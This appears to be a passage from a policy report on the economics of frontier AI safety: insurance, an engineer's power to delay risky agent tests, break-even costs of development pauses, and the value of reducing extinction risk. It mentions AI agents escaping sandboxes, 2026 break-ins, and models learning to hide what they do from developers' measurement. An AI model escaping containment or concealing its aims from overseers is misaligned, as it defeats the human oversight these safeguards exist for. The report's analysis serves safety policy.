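"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He still prefers six to none. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order the bank to stop, and hiring more researchers would not give them that backing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)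 warns that the evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight when deciding what to do.

### Why insurers have done less than they did for boilers

Hartford could price boiler insurance because it had many small, similar risks. Suppose it covered 10,000 boilers and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year. It would expect ten explosions a year, and in most years between 4 and 16. If its inspectors found a way to halve the risk, Hartford would see the saving in its accounts within a few years and could charge careful owners less.

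An insurer of frontier AI developers has only a handful of customers and almost no claims history. Even if five companies operated for six years without a disaster, that would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk per company is below about 10%. The losses from a single disaster might exceed the insurer's assets. Boilers rarely explode together, but several AI companies might have accidents for the same reason because their safeguards share weaknesses.

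Insurers have mostly responded by withdrawing cover. In 2025, several large insurers asked regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions. Since January 2026, the company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers has offered clauses that let them exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.06% of the $500 billion accident in this report's first example.

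New firms do sell cover for narrower risks, such as a customer-service agent giving wrong answers. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has published a standard for AI agents and insures those that pass an audit against it, much as Hartford did with boilers. Combining audits with insurance could work for products that thousands of businesses use in similar ways. It is less promising for a frontier developer's internal tests, unless Congress requires each developer to carry insurance and share the cost of the others' accidents, as nuclear operators do.

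### Who backs the engineer?

On Friday evening, the manager tells the engineer to approve the weekend test. She refuses. She wants a week to copy the software into the sandbox and remove the connection. The delay would cost the company, say, $3 million in idle staff and computers.

Under the ACM's code, members should report risks that might lead to harm, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. But the engineer can work without belonging to the ACM, and so can whoever replaces her. A court might not help her either. In 1980 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who said a drug company had forced her out because she opposed testing a medicine high in saccharin on patients. The court agreed that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee who refuses an order, but found that Pierce's oath did not clearly forbid research that still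 needed official approval. The engineer's case is weaker because she has taken no oath, though it helps her that no official will review her test.

Her company's competitors don't run an institute that grades the company's sandboxes. If they did, its inspectors might mark the company down for overruling her, but they would visit only every two years, which would probably be too late to affect a test that starts tonight.

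If she works at Anthropic, she might tell the METR staff in the building. They could not stop the test, but they could write about it afterwards, and that prospect might make her manager hesitate. She would also remember that OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact there, although the company says it did so over confidential information. Under the accord, her company should soon have an internal safety team and a board committee she can complain to, but the accord does not require a test to wait for their answer.

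That leaves the fine and the insurance. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a serious escape at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that overruling her would break the company's published safety plan, with a 10% chance that California finds out and fines the company the full $1 million. Finally, suppose the insurer would refuse to pay out on a $300 million policy if the company had misdescribed the test.

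| What overruling her puts at risk | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| A fine in California | 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000 |
| The insurance payment | 0.001 × $300 million = $300,000 |
| Both together | $400,000 |

The manager saves $3 million by going ahead, so neither will change his mind. If he put the risk at 1 in 100, as the engineer does, the insurance alone would be worth $3 million and he would have reason to wait. A penalty that depends on an accident deters only a manager who already believes the accident may happen, and this manager and the engineer disagree about that.

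If the law required a licensed engineer's signature before the test could begin, the manager's estimate would not matter. He could ask another engineer to sign, but that engineer would be risking a licence and would want to know why the first had refused. The company would have to pay for the week's delay even when the first engineer was wrong. If its engineers stopped ten tests a year and only two were dangerous, the eight needless delays would cost $24 million.

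Sharma's licence would give the engineer this power only if it covered research tests. A company could give her that power at once, without a licence or a law, by adopting the rule that many refineries already have. But the company could also withdraw it without outside approval when a launch is late.

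## Whether the avoided harm is worth the cost

The manager who overruled the engineer weighed $3 million of delay against his own guess at the risk. Judges sometimes make the same comparison. In 1932 an American court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care, although most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues explain that the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

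Premise 4 uses nearly the same formula, but with the fall in probability instead of the probability itself. A measure's break-even reduction is its cost divided by the loss from an accident. This is how far the measure must lower the probability of an accident to repay its cost. The formula is useful because nobody knows how likely a major AI accident is, but an engineer may still be able to judge whether two weeks of repairs could plausibly lower the risk by half a percentage point.

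### A two-week halt

OpenAI kept selling its products during its pauses in 2026. If it had halted everything for two weeks and earned nothing, it would have lost $1.9 billion in sales, based on annualised revenue of close to $50 billion in late September. Press reports at the time put that revenue at about $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors had applied the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to an old figure of $40 billion.

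On 6 November OpenAI received the first $11 billion of a new funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports. Suppose that an accident would destroy a quarter of that, or $312.5 billion. The break-even reduction is then

1.9 / 312.5 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points. With the older figures of $70 billion in revenue and a $1.4 trillion valuation it would be 0.77 points, so the correction makes little difference.

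The valuation can matter much more. Anthropic's annualised revenue is $81 billion, so two weeks of revenue is $3.1 billion. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion with the shares promised to staff. At those values, the halt would have to lower the risk by 1.0 or 0.7 percentage points to break even. But the research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic is worth only $150 billion. A quarter of that is $37.5 billion, so the halt would have to lower the risk by more than eight points.

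The assumption that an accident would cost OpenAI a quarter of its value is also a guess. Union Carbide lost about that share in the month after Bhopal, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that Volkswagen and Boeing are still giants after their scandals. If the loss were only 5%, the break-even would be 3.1 points.

Counting other companies' losses strengthens the case for the halt. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that an incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the damage would be. If rivals together lost as much as OpenAI, the industry's break-even would be 0.3 points. If they were worth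 $3 trillion and lost 4%, as the average utility did after Three Mile Island, it would be 0.44 points.

Whether a two-week halt could lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points depends on how high the risk is to begin with. If the chance of a major accident over the next year is 5%, the halt has to remove about an eighth of it. That seems possible for a team that spends the two weeks trying to break out of its own sandboxes and fixing the weaknesses it finds. If the chance is 1%, the halt has to remove about three-fifths of it, which is a lot to expect from two weeks' work.

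Cheaper measures break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. The engineer's extra week costs $3 million, so it breaks even if it cuts by about 1 in 100,000 the chance of an accident that would cost the company $312.5 billion. The manager put the chance of a serious escape at 1 in 1,000. Even on his estimate, the week would just pay for itself if one serious escape in a hundred led to such an accident and her changes prevented the escape.

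### When the company also loses its lead

Now suppose that rivals use the two weeks to pull ahead, and the halted company permanently loses a tenth of its value, or $125 billion. Its break-even rises to

(125 + 1.9) / 312.5 ≈ 0.41,

or 41 percentage points. No halt could achieve that unless an accident was already quite likely. Even a small loss of position is enough to spoil the case. If the halt lowers the risk by a full point, it saves the company $3.1 billion. After the lost sales, that leaves $1.2 billion to cover any loss of position, which is a thousandth of the company's value.

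A tenth is probably too high for a two-week delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports nearly 50% growth in one quarter, or about 6% every two weeks. If all of that growth came from new models and OpenAI never caught up, a two-week delay would lower its revenue by about 6%. New models do matter a great deal, since models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But OpenAI grew nearly 50% in a quarter when it had paused some of its training.

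Most of the $125 billion would go to the company's rivals, so the industry as a whole would not lose it. The halt would therefore have to lower the risk by 41 points to be worthwhile for the company's shareholders, but by only 0.3 points for someone who owns shares in every AI company.

If all the companies halt together, each keeps its place. Suppose there are five equal companies, and an accident at one costs it $312.5 billion and each of the others $78 billion. If every halt lowers the chance of an accident at that company by d, each company avoids

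d × 312.5 + 4 × d × 78 ≈ d × 625

billion dollars of expected loss, because its rivals' accidents would have hurt it too. It pays $1.9 billion for this.

| Who halts, and whose money counts | Cost ($ billion) | Loss avoided ($ billion) | Break-even (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, which keeps its place | 1.9 | 312.5 | 0.6 |
| One company, which loses a tenth of its value | 126.9 | 312.5 | 41 |
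| One company, counting the whole industry's money | 1.9 | 625 | 0.3 |
| Five together, counting each company's own money | 1.9 | 625 | 0.3 |

If AI companies halt together, each company's interest matches the industry's, except for whatever they lose to developers who don't join. The interests no longer match if an accident at one company would benefit its rivals, as the grounding of Boeing's aircraft may have benefited Airbus.

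Anthropic has acted on this logic, though not consistently. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. Yet on the day it listed its shares, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the company did delay its next model by at least six weeks. Its leaders may expect such a delay to lose them little ground, or they may be weighing harm to people other than shareholders.

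### Later losses and unknown probabilities

Investors care less about a distant loss than a near one. Mowshowitz puts the return on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5% a year. At that rate, $312.5 billion lost five years from now counts as $208 billion today, and the break-even for a halt rises from 0.6 to 0.9 points. This discounting is right for a loss of a fixed amount, but an accident that destroys a quarter of a growing company does more damage the later it happens. If investors expect the company to grow about as fast as they discount the future, the two effects roughly cancel out.

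Discounting matters more if a halt only postpones an accident. Suppose there is a 5% chance that agents will cause one, and a halt in which nobody repairs anything delays it by two weeks. The company then gains two weeks' interest on the expected loss:

0.05 × $312.5 billion × 0.085 × 2/52 ≈ $50 million.

That is less than 3% of what the pause costs. A pause is valuable mainly for the work people do during it, so a company that announces one should be able to say what it plans to test and repair.

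Nobody can say in advance how much that work will lower the risk, but a company maximising expected value needs only an estimate of the average reduction. Suppose the engineers think two weeks of testing has a 90% chance of finding nothing important and a 10% chance of revealing a flaw whose repair lowers the risk by ten percentage points. The average reduction is one point, so the halt is worth its $1.9 billion cost if the company keeps its place. But nine out of ten such halts will look like a waste of money, and a manager who has ordered two may find it hard to order a third.

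Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average loss from an accident understates the expected saving when the two rise together. Suppose a company considers two views equally likely. On the first, the halt lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and an accident would cost $100 billion, so the halt saves $0.1 billion. On the second, it lowers the risk by 1.1 points and an accident would cost $525 billion, so it saves $5.8 billion. The expected saving is $2.9 billion, well above the cost of the halt. A company that multiplied the averages would get slightly under $1.9 billion and might reject the halt.

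An insurance premium could serve as an outside estimate of the risk. But according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company therefore has to rely on its own estimate, and some of the people making that estimate may be keen to launch.

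### What society should be willing to pay

Share prices leave out almost everything the public could lose. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

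American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. But some of the money spent on avoiding it would achieve nothing. Jones therefore sets the best share of GDP to spend, s, by

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With values that Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP to reduce the risk.

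In the full model, people face a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each further dollar removes less than the last. Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that, under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year in the United States. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

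Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones solved the model ten million times with different values, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of cases. In a third of cases it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For example, it is zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and everything else stays as in the main case.

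None of these results gives any weight to future generations. Jones discounts the future by only 1% a year. At the 8.5% that Anthropic's lenders ask, lives saved ten years from now would count for about half as much. Halving the value of life in his model lowers the main answer from 15.8% to 8.3%, so the sum would still be very large at an investor's discount rate.

The weak point in Jones's model is the effectiveness of safety spending, which he assumes because nobody has measured it. The world may not have enough researchers or good ideas to turn trillions of dollars into safer AI. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on safety alongside it, so his model does not directly address whether to halt development.

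His value of life can be applied to a halt, though. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A halt that costs $1.9 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance that they all die by about one in 1.8 million. If users lost a hundred times as much as the company by waiting for better products, the required reduction would be about one in 18,000. Both are far below the 0.6-point reduction that shareholders would need.

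Too much caution can also do harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes in a footnote that looser rules on pilot training and spare fuel might save lives overall, because cheaper flights would draw people away from driving, which is more dangerous.

Jones thinks AI companies' choices have "huge externalities", or harms to others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

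### Is harm to the industry the right measure?

A share price can't fall below zero, which limits how much harm it can measure. If an accident that destroys a quarter of OpenAI's value counts as $312.5 billion, human extinction counts as at most $1.25 trillion, only four times as much. Some people inside the companies take the possibility of extinction seriously. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from current models low.

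Counting only the industry's losses can also lead companies to buy the wrong protection. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the industry $625 billion. Spending $1 billion on containment lowers the chance to 0.6%, which saves the industry an expected $2.5 billion. Spending $1 billion on lobbying and public relations leaves the chance unchanged but halves the industry's losses, which saves it an expected $3.1 billion or so. Lobbying would save the industry more, but it would not protect anyone else.

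People who use the industry argument can reply that they are addressing managers and investors who have not been moved by harm to strangers. They can also treat the industry's loss as a minimum estimate of the total loss. If better containment pays for itself by preventing the industry's loss alone, counting the public's losses can only strengthen the case, unless the measure also harms the public, for example by delaying a treatment. But a measure that costs the industry more than it saves may still be well worth taking for the public's sake, so failing the industry's test is not enough reason to reject it.

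A limited accident might do some good by prompting reform. American nuclear operators founded their inspection institute after Three Mile Island, and Massachusetts passed its boiler law after the Brockton explosion. Suppose an AI accident did $50 billion of damage but led to reforms that lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The reforms would prevent $100 billion of expected damage, twice what the accident caused.

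That is a reason to learn as much as possible from any accident, but a poor reason to be careless. If reform followed only one accident in four, the expected value of the reform would be $25 billion, half the damage. The break-ins of 2026 had led to no new federal law by November. Careless companies can't choose the size of their accidents, and a weak sandbox may allow one much worse than would be needed as a warning. Companies can learn many of the same lessons from near misses, without victims, if they report and investigate them.

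Visible rigour may also make people overconfident. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. AI has a further difficulty, because models can learn to hide what they are doing. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models share its aims "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

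Suppose an audit lowers the risk of each agent test by 30%, and the reassured company then runs twice as many tests. The total risk rises to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times what it was before. The audit reduces total risk only if the number of tests grows by less than about 43%. But a company may still take risks without an audit, as OpenAI did in July when it ran tens of thousands of agents without the monitoring it used elsewhere. Outsiders can reduce the danger by trying to break the safeguards and publishing what they find, including failures. This works better for a sandbox than for a model's intentions, which are much harder to check.

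*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, arguing that nobody can safely build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods, however rigorous the work. It says humanity would not survive a failure, and so could not learn from one.

Even on this view, rigour can be worth its cost. If it lowered the chance of extinction from 90% to 89%, that reduction would be worth $34 trillion to Americans alone, by Jones's figures. But not building the system would avoid the entire 90% risk. A calculation that compares only careful and careless development leaves out this option, which matters most to someone who holds this view, although they would also have to count any benefits people gave up by not building the system.

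A sufficiently strict safety standard would also sometimes forbid development. The physicist Arthur Compton resolved to leave the atomic bomb project if calculations showed more than three chances in a million of setting the atmosphere on fire. Physicists could calculate this risk because they understood the relevant laws. A frontier developer with a similar limit could not show today that a superintelligence would meet it, so the developer would have to wait.

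Amodei says in his September essay that waiting could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment, the effort to make AI share its developers' aims (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe "ridiculously optimistic". The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn enough from weaker models to get the first superintelligence right. Better sandboxes can prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, though they cannot resolve this disagreement.
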